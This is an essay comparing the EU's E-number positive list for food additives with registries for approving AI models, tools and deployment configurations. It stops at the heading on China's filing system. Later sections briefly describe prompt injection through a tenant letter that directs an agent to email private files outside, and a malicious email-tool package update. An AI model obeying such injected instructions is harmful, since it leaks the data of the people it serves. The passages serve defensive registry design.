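# Approving and delisting AI system components: what the E-number regime for food additives suggests

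## Positive lists, E numbers and AI components

E numbers are the European Union's codes for food additives, which are colours, preservatives, sweeteners, thickeners and similar substances that manufacturers add to food for a technical purpose. Vitamin C is E 300 when used as an antioxidant, and xanthan gum, a thickener, is E 415. Food labels must state what an additive does in the product and give either its name or its number. Manufacturers may use only the additives on the Union list, and only in the foods and under the conditions it specifies. The list is in Annexes II and III to the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1333/2008* (2008). The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses the risks, and its web page *Food additives* puts the number of authorised substances at more than 300.

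The E-number regime dates from 1962. Since then, European authorities have approved, restricted and sometimes delisted food additives. That record can help test a similar idea for artificial intelligence: an official list of the models, tools or set-ups that an organisation may use.

### Positive lists, ban lists and registers of record

A positive list prohibits everything not on it for the regulated use. *Council Directive 89/107/EEC* (1989) required the Council of the European Communities to draw up such a list for food additives and authorise those on it "to the exclusion of all others". Under a list of bans, everything is lawful until an authority adds it to the list. The two kinds of list could permit exactly the same substances on a given day, but they treat unexamined substances differently. A list of bans allows such a substance to be sold while the authority gathers a case against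 it, whereas a positive list keeps it off the market until someone makes a case for it. Most of the cost of making that case falls on whoever wants to sell the substance.

In May 2006, Japan switched from something close to a negative list to a positive list for traces of pesticides, veterinary drugs and feed additives in food. The Australian Department of Agriculture (2006) told exporters that, under the old law, Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare could act only on the limited number of chemicals for which it had set maximum residue limits. Residues of other chemicals were in effect permitted. The ministry's *Introduction of the Positive List System for Agricultural Chemical Residues in Foods* (2005) describes the new rule, under which food may not be distributed if it contains more than a certain level of a chemical that has no limit of its own.

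A positive list forbids things only within its scope, so much depends on how the law defines that scope. The European Union's 2008 regulation excludes flavourings, nutrients and processing aids (substances that help in manufacture and remain in the food only as residues with no technical effect). Ordinary salt preserves food but does not count as an additive. Disputes over what counts as an additive are common enough that the regulation includes a procedure for settling them. The scope of a list of approved AI tools would probably be more contested, since a plug-in that a model can call may do the same job as a script that an employee wrote in an afternoon.

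A register of record, by contrast, lists what exists without approving it. The Codex Alimentarius, the international food-standards programme of two United Nations agencies, keeps one for additives. According to the introduction to Codex Alimentarius' *Class Names and the International Numbering System for Food Additives* (1989), inclusion "does not imply approval by Codex", and the list may contain substances that the agencies' joint expert committee has never evaluated. Its numbers are largely the same as the European ones without the letter E, so the same number can appear on both a register of record and a positive list.

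People easily confuse the two functions, and official wording sometimes adds to the confusion. The glossary on EFSA's page describes an E number as a sign that an additive "has passed safety tests and has been approved for use". That is a fair account of how most additives get their codes, but a code still identifies its substance after the approval ends. Only the current Union list shows whether the substance may be used in food.

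### From separate lists to one

The first common list covered colours. In October 1962 the Council of the European Economic Community, which then had six member countries, adopted the *Council Directive on the approximation of the rules of the Member States* (1962). Its preamble puts public health first, but the practical complaint was that national rules on food colours differed, which kept goods from crossing borders. The directive therefore barred governments from authorising any colour outside its annex and from imposing a general prohibition on any colour inside it. Anyone selling a listed colour had to print its number on the container, though the number did not have to appear on the finished food. The numbers came from a new "European Economic Community numbering system", which is the origin of E numbers.

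The 1962 list regulated less than later ones did. It set purity criteria for each colour but let each country decide which foods could contain it. It did not change national rules on paprika, turmeric and saffron, which colour food only as a side effect. If a listed colour looked dangerous, a country could suspend its use for up to a year while the Council decided unanimously whether to change the list.

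Preservatives followed in *Council Directive 64/54/EEC* (1964), which ministers adopted in November 1963 and published the following January. *Council Directive 70/357/EEC* (1970) added antioxidants, and its table already lists ascorbic acid as E 300 in a column headed "EEC No". *Council Directive 74/329/EEC* (1974) added emulsifiers, stabilisers, thickeners and gelling agents. Because research might bring new data on seven of these substances, the ministers gave themselves five years to delete them or change their status.

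These lists developed separately, each with its own annexes and transitional exceptions. The 1989 directive set general criteria for all of them: an additive had to meet a reasonable technological need, pose no health hazard at the proposed level of use as far as could be judged from the available evidence, and not mislead the consumer. Three directives in 1994 and 1995 then divided additives into sweeteners, colours and everything else. The European Union's new colours directive partly replaced the 1962 text.

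The 2008 regulation brought all this into one law. It also changed the legal form, since a directive instructs national governments to amend their own laws, whereas a regulation binds businesses directly in every member state. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1129/2011* (2011) filled in the single list, Annex II, and most of its entries applied only from June 2013, about half a century after the first list of colours. The Commission checked existing approvals for continued need and compliance as it moved them to the new list, but left new EFSA risk assessments to a separate re-evaluation programme.

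### Who assesses and who decides

A companion law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1331/2008* (2008), sets out the procedure for changing the list. It assigns the scientific judgement and the legal decision to different bodies.

An applicant, usually a company or trade group but sometimes a member state, sends a file to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission can also open a case itself. It must ask EFSA for an opinion on a new additive, but can skip this step for a removal or a change of conditions that is not liable to affect human health. EFSA has nine months from receipt of a valid application to give its opinion, and longer if it needs more data from the applicant. Its formal role ends when it publishes the opinion.

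The Commission then has nine months to put a draft regulation before a standing committee of the member states. It must take account of EFSA's opinion but may depart from it if it explains why. It may also drop the proposal at any stage. The European Commission's *Common Authorisation Procedure*, a short guide for applicants, calls the last step "regulatory procedure with scrutiny", which means that the European Parliament and the Council of ministers can still oppose the measure. If the deadlines are not suspended, the two main stages take up to eighteen months.

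The split exists because approval depends on more than toxicology. The companion law allows the Commission to weigh social, economic, traditional, ethical and environmental factors, and whether inspectors could enforce the rule. Nitrites (E 249 and E 250), for example, can form carcinogenic nitrosamines in meat, but they also inhibit the bacterium that causes botulism. In its 2011 regulation, the European Commission kept them on the list, citing EFSA's opinion on these effects and the need to keep certain traditional foods on the market. A toxicologist can estimate both health risks, but someone accountable to voters, or at least to governments, should decide how much weight to give traditional foods.

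The member states sit on the committee, carry out the inspections, and monitor how much of each additive people consume.

### Two approvals that ended

Avoparcin and Brown FK are the standard examples of E numbers without a current approval, but neither was a widely eaten food additive that authorities later proved dangerous.

Avoparcin, E 715, was an antibiotic that farmers gave to animals in feed. It was never approved for human food or included in the Union list. It had an E number only because feed additives also carried them at the time, under a separate directive of 1970. Denmark banned it in May 1995 and Germany in January 1996. *Commission Directive 97/6/EC* (1997) then deleted entry "No E715" for the whole Community, as an interim precaution against antibiotic resistance spreading to human medicine.

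EU law allowed the food dye Brown FK (E 154) only in kippers, at no more than 20 milligrams per kilogram (Aguilar, Charrondiere and colleagues, 2010, *Scientific Opinion on the re-evaluation of Brown FK (E 154)*). In 1986 a British minister, Donald Thompson, told Parliament that he believed Ireland was the only other Community country to permit it, which he attributed to differing dietary habits (Hansard, *Food additives*). He also said that the Community's scientific committee had given the dye a positive safety evaluation and that the Commission was proposing to make every member state accept it on smoked fish. But in 2010 EFSA announced that it could not reach a conclusion on the dye's safety because the toxicity data were too limited. The following year the Commission left Brown FK off the new Union list, noting that nobody used it any more. The older approval remained in force until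 that list took effect in June 2013.

### What an AI registry could list

An AI component here means any part of an AI system that a registry might list. Several kinds of part could be listed, and they behave differently.

The most obvious component is a model version. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which the developer sets by training it on data. A model version is one fixed set of weights, with a name or date to distinguish it from other versions. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to them, so they can switch a version off for everyone. Others release open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. People can keep using those copies whatever the developer or a regulator later decides.

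A tool is software that a model can call, such as a web search, a database query or a function that sends an email or makes a payment. An agent combines a model with tools and runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action without a person approving each step.

The remaining candidate is the deployment configuration, meaning a particular model with its instructions, tools, permissions and users, as put into service. Suppose a city housing office uses one model version in two ways. In the first, it summarises tenants' letters for caseworkers and can read files but not change them. In the second, it answers the letters itself and can suspend a rent subsidy. The weights are identical, but an error in the first use wastes some of a caseworker's time, while one in the second may leave a tenant homeless. Approving the model version alone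 would therefore tell the office very little about whether the second use is acceptable. A milder form of this problem arises in food law, which is why Brown FK was approved only for kippers.

### Why anyone would want such a list

A government could impose a positive list by law, as the EU does for additives. A hospital group, a bank or a ministry could also run one through its purchasing rules, which would bind only its own staff and suppliers. The benefits are similar in both cases. A shared list lets one capable team examine a model once, so forty departments need not each repeat the work, which the smaller ones may not have anybody competent to do. The list also excludes components that nobody has examined, such as a new plug-in that an employee connects to the case files to save time. If a fault comes to light, the organisation can use a common code to find every place where the component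 is running. Suppliers also stand to gain, as the food trade did in 1962, because one approval would replace many incompatible ones.

However, a list can be slow to change, which keeps out improvements, including safety fixes. It can also become outdated without appearing so. Buyers may also read a code as a seal of quality, a mistake that the glossary definition of an E number encourages.

The food additive regime consists of separable parts: a code, an entry with conditions, evidence before approval, later re-evaluation, a power to withdraw, and rules for goods still on the shelf after withdrawal. Because these parts rest on different assumptions, neither the regime's longevity nor the obvious differences between a dye and a language model settles whether it suits AI. A code can be given to anything stable enough to name, but a nine-month safety opinion is useful only if the product stays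 the same until the opinion arrives. Many AI components, unlike dyes, change within that time. Some parts may therefore carry over intact while others fail or need new rules. Each has to be judged on what it does for food, how well it has done it, and whether AI components have the properties it relies on.

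## What the code identifies, and what counts as a new component

The code is the easiest part of the E-number regime to copy, since it only has to name an item. Deciding whether the code still applies is harder once an authority withdraws the item or its maker starts producing it differently.

### Codes without approvals

The Codex register, the International Numbering System, is wider than the Union list. It has numbers for gardenia blue (165) and Citrus Red No. 2 (121), neither of which the EU has approved for food. Its 2019 edition still includes the delisted Brown FK at 154. The entry is deliberate, since Codex Alimentarius describes the system as an open list whose primary purpose is identification.

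A number is useful for that purpose partly because names change. According to the Codex Committee on Food Additives' *Electronic Working Group (EWG) Invitation* (2026), a group chaired by Belgium is to reopen the discussion of what to call number 165.

Codes also remain in place after an additive is withdrawn. The European Commission deleted avoparcin's entry, which listed its chemical formula, the animals that could receive it, their maximum age and the permitted content, but it did not retire the code. Anyone who finds "E 715" in an old feed catalogue, such as a researcher tracing the history of antibiotic resistance, can still work out that it means avoparcin.

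No rule guarantees this permanence. The European Union's 2008 regulation requires each entry to state an additive's name and E number, but it has no provision on who assigns the numbers or whether a deleted number may be reused. Not reusing old codes is a custom, and Codex has not always followed it.

The Codex Committee on Food Additives' *Information Document/Table on INS for Deleted and Re-used Numbers* lists nine reused numbers. Number 164 meant saffron until 1992 and has meant gardenia yellow since 2001. Number 930 changed in 1990 from a preservative to calcium peroxide, which treats flour. In 2004 Codex moved the sweetener D-tagatose from 962 to 963 to give 962 to another sweetener, which already had that number in the EU. The document proposes reusing a number only within the same functional class. That rule would have prevented the change to 930 but allowed the change from saffron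 to gardenia yellow, which is probably easier to miss because both are colours.

Several numbers that Europe deleted also now refer to different substances. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 76/399/EEC* (1976) removed nine colours from the common list, and six of their numbers refer to something else in the 2019 Codex register. E 103 was Chrysoine S, a synthetic yellow, and 103 is now alkanet, which comes from a plant root. E 181 was the pigment burnt umber, and 181 is now tannic acid. E 121 was orchil, a dye from lichens, but 121 is now Citrus Red No. 2 and orchil is 182. Of the other three numbers, 125 still refers to the same dye, under another name, and 111 and 126 are not in the register. The EU has not approved any of the six replacements as food additives, so the overlap has caused little trouble on European labels. It could still mislead someone who looks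 up an old code in a new list.

Codex had some excuse for reusing numbers, because most of its three-digit numbers were already taken. Software identifiers do not run out, so an AI registry has no need to reuse codes. It also has a strong reason to avoid doing so, because old logs and contracts will refer to each code for years.

### How shoppers read E numbers

EFSA's glossary presents an E number as a sign of approval, but many shoppers take it as a warning. *Consumer Distrust about E-numbers* calls this "the paradox of E-numbers", a phrase from Haen (2014). The code is supposed to show that scientists have found an additive safe, yet consumers associate it with harmful chemicals. *Agro-Food Byproducts as a New Source of Natural Food Additives* similarly says that the system was meant to reassure consumers but made some of them wary. However, reassurance is unlikely to have been the main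 aim at first, because the 1962 directive did not require the number to appear on the finished food.

In an experiment described in FoodNavigator's *If it’s natural, it’s good…but what's natural?* (2017), participants judged an additive less natural and riskier when it appeared as an E number than when it appeared as a natural extract, even though the researchers told them the potential cancer risk was the same.

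It is less clear how much this matters in a shop. FoodNavigator's *Clean-label or choice-blindness* (2015) reports a study, led by Tracy Cheung of Utrecht University, in which consumers paid much less attention to ingredient lists than they said they did. The study was commissioned by Unilever, a food company with an interest in the answer. Its finding is compatible with the earlier one, because people may react to a code when an experimenter shows it to them but rarely look for it otherwise.

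Buyers who consult an AI registry are more likely to trust a code too much, and they can easily make the same mistake with China's filing numbers for generative AI services. A registry can reduce the risk by always displaying a code with its current status and the date of the last check.

### When a changed additive becomes a different one

A code also has to cope with changes in the thing it names. Article 12 of the European Union's 2008 regulation deals with this in four steps:

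1. The additive is already on the Union list.
2. Its maker significantly changes the production method or the starting materials, or the particle size changes.
3. The law then treats the result as a different additive, even if its name and chemical formula are the same.
4. Nobody may sell it until the Commission adds a new entry or changes the specification, which is the legal description of what the substance must be.

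The word "significant" applies to changes in production methods and starting materials but not to changes in particle size. Very small particles can behave differently in the body, which became an issue in the EU's withdrawal of titanium dioxide. The regulation does not define "significant", but its preamble gives examples, such as moving from plant extraction to fermentation or genetically modifying the micro-organism a maker already uses.

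Stevia sweeteners show how the rule works. The code E 960 originally covered steviol glycosides, the plant's sweet compounds, extracted from its leaves. One of them, rebaudioside M, tastes more like sugar than the main ones but makes up less than 1% of the leaf. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2021/1156* (2021) describes a February 2018 application to produce it by treating leaf extract with enzymes from genetically modified yeasts. The applicant asked only for a change to the existing specification. EFSA found no safety concern and considered that the existing acceptable daily intake (the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk) could also cover the new product. But it wanted a separate specification because the new process might leave different impurities.

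The Commission went further and created a new entry, E 960c. It renamed the leaf extract E 960a and let companies keep selling it as E 960 for a transitional period. A third version, E 960b, comes from fermentation. The three have separate specifications but share one set of maximum limits, according to a Welsh Government (2026) decision authorising another way to make E 960b. Welsh ministers made this decision for Wales alone, under powers in the 2008 procedure law, so one code can depend on several authorities.

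Smaller changes can lead to an amended specification. In December 2022 a company applied to use a different yeast strain to make the enzymes for one form of E 960c. EFSA published its opinion in May 2025 and again found no safety concern. It left the Commission to decide which of two existing specifications to amend, and recommended adding an entry for one more substance, kaurenoic acid. The draft that would permit the strain, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) …/… amending the Annex to Regulation (EU) No 231/2012* (2026), reached the Council in July 2026, more than three and a half years after the application.

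In another case, new strains of the bacterium *E. coli* changed the residual proteins and solvents in E 960c and its particle size. *Safety evaluation of the modification of the food additive* records that EFSA's panel agreed to two new specification entries, one for each resulting preparation.

Toxicologists can say whether a difference between products is likely to affect health, but they cannot settle whether a new product should have its own code. That is a choice about how to organise the list, and an AI registry would have to make it far more often.

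### What fixes the identity of an AI component

The name that customers use for a model is often an alias, which the company can point at a newer version. OpenAI, for instance, offered a model under the alias gpt-4o and also under dated names such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, each of which refers to one fixed version. In October 2024 OpenAI pointed gpt-4o at a newer version, so unchanged software that called gpt-4o began using different weights. An organisation that had approved "gpt-4o" before then would have been running a model it had never examined.

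Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, describe how updates affect users who have learned from experience when to trust a system. After an update, the same input may produce a different output, and users may have no way of finding out why or which of their old habits still make sense.

A cryptographic hash identifies a model much more reliably than a name does, for anyone who holds the model's files. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. An inspector can check whether the files on a server match the registered ones by comparing their hash with the one in the registry.

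A hash shows that two files differ but not whether the difference matters. Converting a model file to another format changes its hash, and so does retraining the model to behave badly. Quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory, falls between these cases. Like a change of particle size in a food additive, it leaves the component nominally the same but may alter what it does. Hashes also do not help customers of a hosted model, who never receive the weights and have to rely on the developer's word.

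Model signing provides evidence of where a model's files came from. The developer lists the hashes of all the files and signs the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the files are the ones the developer signed. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released a tool for this in April 2025. The signature isn't evidence of quality, because a careless developer can sign a bad model as easily as a good one.

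An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries, with their versions. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats for software inventories, have fields for AI. When a fault appears in a base model, an organisation can use the inventory to find every system built on that model. But the supplier fills in the inventory, and may describe the training data too vaguely for anyone to check.

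The European Union's regulation requires food additives sold between businesses to carry a batch or lot mark as well as a name or E number. An AI registry could likewise use a hash alongside each component's code. Inspectors could then tell from the hash which version was running, and a trivial patch would change the hash but not the code, so it would not look like a new component.

Tools are harder to identify. A model chooses a tool partly by reading a description that the tool's supplier wrote in ordinary language. A supplier can submit a harmless description for approval and later add instructions that mislead the model, without changing the tool's code. The code can change as well. In September 2025 an update to postmark-mcp, a package that let models send email, added a line that secretly copied every message to an outside address. Earlier versions had worked as users expected. A registry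 would therefore need hashes of the description, the accepted inputs and the code. If the tool runs on the supplier's own server, outsiders cannot hash the code and have to rely on contracts and repeated tests.

### The Model Context Protocol registry

One public register of AI tools already exists. The AI company Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools, in November 2024. An official registry of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools through the protocol, opened in preview in September 2025.

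To publish in the registry, a developer first proves control of a GitHub account or web domain, which stops strangers from publishing under a company's name. The developer then submits a record with the server's name, version and description, and either the location of its software package or the web address where it runs. The registry does not hold the code. Publishers cannot rewrite the record of an existing version, so a change requires a new version number.

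Each version has one of three status labels. "Active" is the default, and means that nobody has marked the version as outdated or removed it. "Deprecated" means that users should move away from the version, though it may still work. "Deleted" means that the version has left the catalogue, although its record normally remains retrievable so that people running other catalogues can see what happened to it. Moderators remove malware, spam and illegal content when they learn of it, but they do not assess each server before listing it.

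The MCP registry is therefore a register of record, like the Codex one, and "active" does not mean approved. It handles retired codes better than Codex does, because a deleted version keeps its name and number. A positive list built on it would need additional status labels, at least for approval and for suspension during an investigation. It would also have to deal with servers that run at a web address, because the record fixes only the address and the operator can replace the software behind it.

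### Two rules for systems that change

Under a rule like Article 12, an AI system that its developer updates every few weeks could need a new approval each time. Regulators have begun to specify which updates need a new review.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires a high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on the market. For many such systems, the provider carries out the check itself. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with requirements such as accuracy and human oversight or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as substantial modifications.

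Ferrario and Hatherley read this as a rule about identity, since it determines when a system legally remains the same one. They also find it too coarse for users, because retraining within the assessed limits can still make a system less accurate for one group of people, which its users would want to know. They propose measuring several qualities of a system and sorting the results into levels. A change of level prompts a formal response, while a smaller change that matters to users only has to be disclosed to them. In a toy example that measures only accuracy, the boundaries are 0.68 and 0.9. The levels are meant to prevent constant reassessment over small fluctuations, but a system hovering around 0.9 would keep crossing the boundary, so the rule would need some margin.

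The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves some changes to medical devices in advance. When applying for authorisation, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the modifications it expects to make, how it will carry out and test them, and what risks they bring. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can release those modifications without applying again.

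The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI devices in December 2024. According to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (González, Fuchs and colleagues, 2024), a plan can cover retraining, a different model architecture, compatibility with new equipment, or a new group of patients. It cannot cover a new intended use or changes that introduce new risks. The case for such plans is that re-approval under the old system was slow and expensive, so manufacturers rarely updated their devices and hospitals kept using obsolete models. González and colleagues cite a finding that only 2% of FDA-approved AI devices reported an update with new data. That is very low for software, though some manufacturers may have updated without reporting it.

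The tests are the weak point. González and colleagues note that neither the FDA's guidance nor the AI Act defines what counts as better or worse performance. The manufacturer has to propose the measures and say in advance what it will do if a new version helps some patients and harms others.

A plan of this kind might have spared the stevia producer most of its wait. The specification could have allowed any yeast strain of a certain type, as long as the product stayed within set impurity limits. But EFSA's review led it to recommend an entry for a substance that the proposed specification had left out, and a plan written in 2021 might have omitted that substance too.

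### Three changes under three rules

Suppose the city housing office from the earlier example also has an approved system that reads rent-subsidy files and advises a caseworker, who decides whether each household still qualifies. Under the AI Act, systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits are high-risk. Suppose also that the office's registry borrowed the FDA's method and approved a plan for retraining the model every quarter, as long as error rates on a fixed set of test files do not rise for any group of tenants.

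The office now wants to make three changes. The first is a fine-tune, which is further training on a small set of examples, here last quarter's decisions. The second is a new system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every file), with an instruction to advise against any household with a missing document. The third is a tool that lets the model suspend payments itself.

| Change | Article 12, by analogy | AI Act | Change control plan, by analogy |
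|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Probably a different component, because the training data and weights are new. The office must wait for a new entry or specification. | No new assessment if the original one covered this retraining. Otherwise it depends on the effect on accuracy and other requirements. | The office can go ahead if the new version passes the planned tests. |
| New system prompt | No change if the registry lists the model version. Possibly a different component if it lists the deployment configuration. | New assessment if the original one did not foresee the change and it affects compliance, as this one may. | Needs review, because the plan covers only retraining. |
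| New tool | The component may be the same, but its use is new. The conditions in its entry would have to forbid this. | New assessment, because the purpose changes from advice to automated decision. | Needs full review, because no plan can cover a new intended use. |

The rules differ most in how they treat the fine-tune. The change control plan is much faster, but it depends on the test files. If these come from the office's own past decisions, a model that has learned to repeat the caseworkers' mistakes will pass.

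A change to the prompt is the smallest edit and the easiest to overlook. It leaves the hash of the weights unchanged, but a family that has lost a payslip may lose its subsidy as a result. The registry should therefore list the deployment configuration and include the prompt in what it hashes. Correcting a spelling mistake should not require a full review, though. A plan could let the office make small edits after running the old and new prompts on several hundred closed files, and require a review if more than a handful of recommendations change.

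The model's code and hash can both be correct even though the approval no longer covers what the office is doing with the tool. Similarly, Brown FK would still have been the listed dye if a manufacturer had put it in sausages, which its approval did not cover.

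## What an entry permits

A substance can be on the Union list without being permitted in any food. By 2011, canthaxanthin (E 161g), a reddish colour, was permitted only in a sausage called saucisse de Strasbourg. The European Commission heard that nobody used it in the sausage any more and dropped that use from its new list. It kept the colour's name and number on the list because drug makers used canthaxanthin, and EU law lets them use only colours that are on the food list. Whether and how a food manufacturer may use an additive depends on the rest of its entry.

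### One entry, field by field

Article 10 of the European Union's 2008 regulation requires an entry to state the additive's name and E number, the foods it may be added to, the conditions of use and, where appropriate, any restriction on selling it directly to consumers. One of the shorter entries in the European Commission's 2011 list permits amaranth (E 123), a dark red dye, in fish roe.

The name and number identify the dye, amaranth. The permitted food is category 09.3, fish roe, but a note excludes sturgeon eggs (caviar). The condition is a maximum of 30 milligrams per kilogram. The restriction on sale, in a general provision at the front of the annex, bars selling amaranth and four other colours directly to consumers.

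Brown FK was approved even more narrowly. It was allowed only in kippers, up to 20 milligrams per kilogram, and could not be used in other foods, such as smoked haddock, at any level. A directive of the European Parliament and Council (1994) also barred direct sales of the dye to consumers.

### Maximum levels and "quantum satis"

Under Article 11 of the regulation, the Commission must set each limit at the lowest level that achieves the desired effect. It must also consider any acceptable daily intake and how much of the additive people probably consume from all sources. The limit normally applies to the food as sold, but for a dried soup it applies to the soup prepared according to the label.

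Many additives have no numerical limit. Their entries read "quantum satis", which means that a manufacturer may use only as much as the purpose requires, must follow good manufacturing practice and must not mislead the consumer. In the 2011 list, this is the general rule for vitamin C, citric acid and most other additives in the largest group. This rule is harder to enforce than a numerical limit. A laboratory can measure whether roe contains more than 30 milligrams of amaranth per kilogram, but an inspector who suspects too much citric acid has to argue about what the recipe needed. The regulation includes a procedure for settling such arguments.

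An AI registry could use both kinds of limit. "No payment above €200" is a maximum level, which software can enforce. "No more access than the task requires" is close to quantum satis, and computer security specialists already follow this rule, which they call least privilege. The second kind suits cases that nobody can foresee in detail, but someone has to judge what each task requires.

### Additives that arrive inside an ingredient

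Under the carry-over principle in Article 18, a compound food may contain an additive that the law allows in one of its ingredients, as long as the amount is no more than normal use of that ingredient would bring. A potato salad may therefore contain amaranth from dyed roe, even though the 2011 list has no entry for amaranth in salads. Conversely, an ingredient made solely for use in a compound food may contain an additive that it could not otherwise contain, as long as the finished food complies.

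Carry-over does not normally apply to food for infants and young children. The 2011 list also excludes twelve kinds of basic food, including honey, butter and dry pasta, and has a longer list of exclusions for colours.

Additives that arrive in a flavouring, an enzyme or another additive must pass a further test. A preservative that only keeps a flavouring fresh can pass into a soft drink under the carry-over rule. If it also preserves the drink, it legally counts as an additive of the drink and must meet the conditions for drinks.

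### Konjac and the jelly mini-cup

Konjac (E 425), a gelling agent from an Asian plant, was lawful in most foods when regulators learned of a choking hazard. Some manufacturers used it in jelly mini-cups, firm sweets that people squeeze from small plastic cups straight into their mouths, and several children outside the EU had choked to death on them.

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 27 March 2002* (2002) suspended the sale and import of jelly confectionery containing konjac, and the use of konjac in making it. The decision attributed the danger to the sweets' shape and size and to konjac's chemical and physical properties. Some manufacturers already printed warnings on the packet, but the Commission considered labels insufficient, especially for children. The suspension covered all konjac jellies because other shapes might carry the same risk.

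The following year the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/52/EC* (2003) made the restriction permanent by adding jelly confectionery to the exceptions in konjac's entry, which already allowed it in "foodstuffs in general" with certain exceptions. Konjac stayed lawful in foods outside these exceptions, and the 2011 list allows up to 10 grams per kilogram in many foods.

But other gelling agents could produce much the same sweet. In April 2004 the Commission suspended the use of sixteen of them in mini-cups, and the *Explanatory Note* to Scotland's implementing regulations lists them. EFSA's *Minutes of the 7th Plenary Meeting* (2004) record that its experts concluded that July that any gelling agent would pose a choking risk, and not only for children, if it produced a sweet of similar size and properties that was eaten in the same way. The European Commission's *Proposal for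 a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004) then sought to ban fifteen gelling agents from mini-cups while leaving their other uses unchanged. By 2011 the restriction also covered pectins.

Regulators took more than two years to move from acting against one ingredient to acting against the product that was killing people. Even then they had to restrict the gelling agents by name, because the Union list has entries for additives, not sweets. But they did define the sweet by how people eat it. Food Standards Scotland's *Import ban on jelly sweets* gives importers the same definition: a firm jelly in a semi-rigid cup, meant to be pressed into the mouth and eaten in one bite.

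An AI registry could repeat the mistake by barring one model from a dangerous set-up. Users would switch to another model and keep everything else. If the danger comes from the set-up, the condition should apply to every model that could be used in it.

### Four possible units for an AI list

Whoever sets up a registry has to decide whether each entry covers a model version, a tool, a deployment configuration or a capability, meaning something a system can do, such as translating a letter or finding flaws in software.

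| Unit | Can the registry identify it? | Can anyone test it alone? | Can an inspector police it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Only roughly, because one ability shades into another. | No. Tests measure it in a particular model, and results vary with instructions and tools. | With difficulty. A general-purpose model keeps its other abilities. |
| Model version | Yes, by its hash, or on the developer's word if the developer hosts it. | Yes, but the test leaves out the tools and users of the real service. | Yes on known servers, but not for private copies of open weights. |
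| Tool | Yes, if the registry can hash its code and description. | Partly. Testers can check what it does when called, but not when a model will call it. | Yes, if every call passes through a gateway that the organisation controls. |
| Deployment configuration | Yes, by a record of all its parts. | Yes, as a whole and in conditions close to real use. | Yes, by comparing the running system with the record. |

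Capabilities make the weakest entries. They resemble the functional classes in food law, such as "colour" and "preservative", which describe what an additive mainly does. A class helps to organise the list but does not authorise anything by itself. A capability is more useful as a condition in another entry, for example "may draft letters but not send them".

The deployment configuration is the best unit for approval because it is closest to what can go wrong, but using it creates many entries. If forty departments each run ten configurations, there are 400 to assess, and many will differ only slightly.

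The Union list avoids some of this repetition by listing substances separately from their uses. Part B of Annex II names every additive once, Part D defines categories of food, and Part E states which additives may go into each category and on what conditions. An AI registry could keep one file of evidence on each model version and tool, and set conditions for categories of use, such as summarising case files for staff. A configuration would need to use approved parts and meet the conditions for its category, so assessors could concentrate on what was new about it.

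The regulation has a procedure for deciding whether a particular food belongs to a category. An AI registry would need one too, because people will disagree about which category some uses belong to. For example, a department may have a system that is meant only to advise caseworkers, but if they accept its advice every time, the system is hard to distinguish from one that decides.

### Why approved parts do not make an approved whole

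Suppose the registry has approved 20 tools and lets departments combine them freely. The tools can form 20 × 19 ÷ 2, or 190, pairs. Each tool is either included or left out, so an agent could have any of 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, non-empty sets. At one minute per test, testing every pair would take just over three hours, and testing every set would take almost two years. Adding a twenty-first tool would double the second figure.

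Testing only the pairs would miss some serious dangers. The city housing office might give an agent one tool that reads incoming letters, another that opens tenants' files and a third that sends email. A stranger could then write a letter containing instructions for the model to email certain files to an outside address. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The theft needs all three tools, because the first brings in the instructions, the second opens the private data and the third sends it out.

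Food law sets shared limits for some combinations of additives. In fish roe, the combined total of sixteen colours may not exceed 300 milligrams per kilogram. Some limits also depend on what else the food contains. In most soft drinks the limit for sorbates, a group of preservatives, is 300 milligrams per litre, but it falls to 250 if the drink also contains benzoates.

Shared limits work best when the effects of similar substances add up. The European Parliament and Council knew in 1994 that these effects might not add up, and the preamble to their colours directive called for research into "cumulative and synergic" effects. The powers of software tools, such as reading a file and sending an email, do not add up because they have no common unit.

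A limit that depends on what else is present carries over better. The registry could sort tools by whether they bring in text from outsiders, open private data or send information out. These three classes give only seven non-empty combinations, few enough to examine carefully, and the registry could forbid combining all three unless a person approves each outgoing message. This works only if the tools are sorted correctly. A web search could be mistaken for a tool that only brings text in, but it also sends out the search terms, and a manipulated model could put a tenant's details in them.

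### Whether carry-over works for software

AI components also come built into other products. An approved document viewer may contain a compression library, and an approved email tool may contain a small language model that summarises long messages. A registry that required a separate entry for every such part would soon have thousands of entries.

The function test from food law distinguishes the compression library from the summariser. The library works only inside the viewer, so the viewer's approval can reasonably cover it. The summariser, like the preservative that also preserves the drink, has a function in the finished system, because the main model acts on its summaries. If it leaves out a tenant's request for more time, the agent may suspend a subsidy that it would otherwise have continued. The summariser should therefore meet the conditions for the finished system.

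Food carry-over also relies on dilution, which has no reliable counterpart in software. A spoonful of dyed roe adds little amaranth to a bowl of salad, but a single sentence in a long document can redirect everything an agent does afterwards. Similarly, a flaw in a minor library can let an attacker control the whole machine. Even the compression library therefore belongs in the inventory of parts, although it needs no approval of its own. For the most sensitive uses, a registry could suspend carry-over, as the EU generally does for baby food.

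### China's filing of generative AI services

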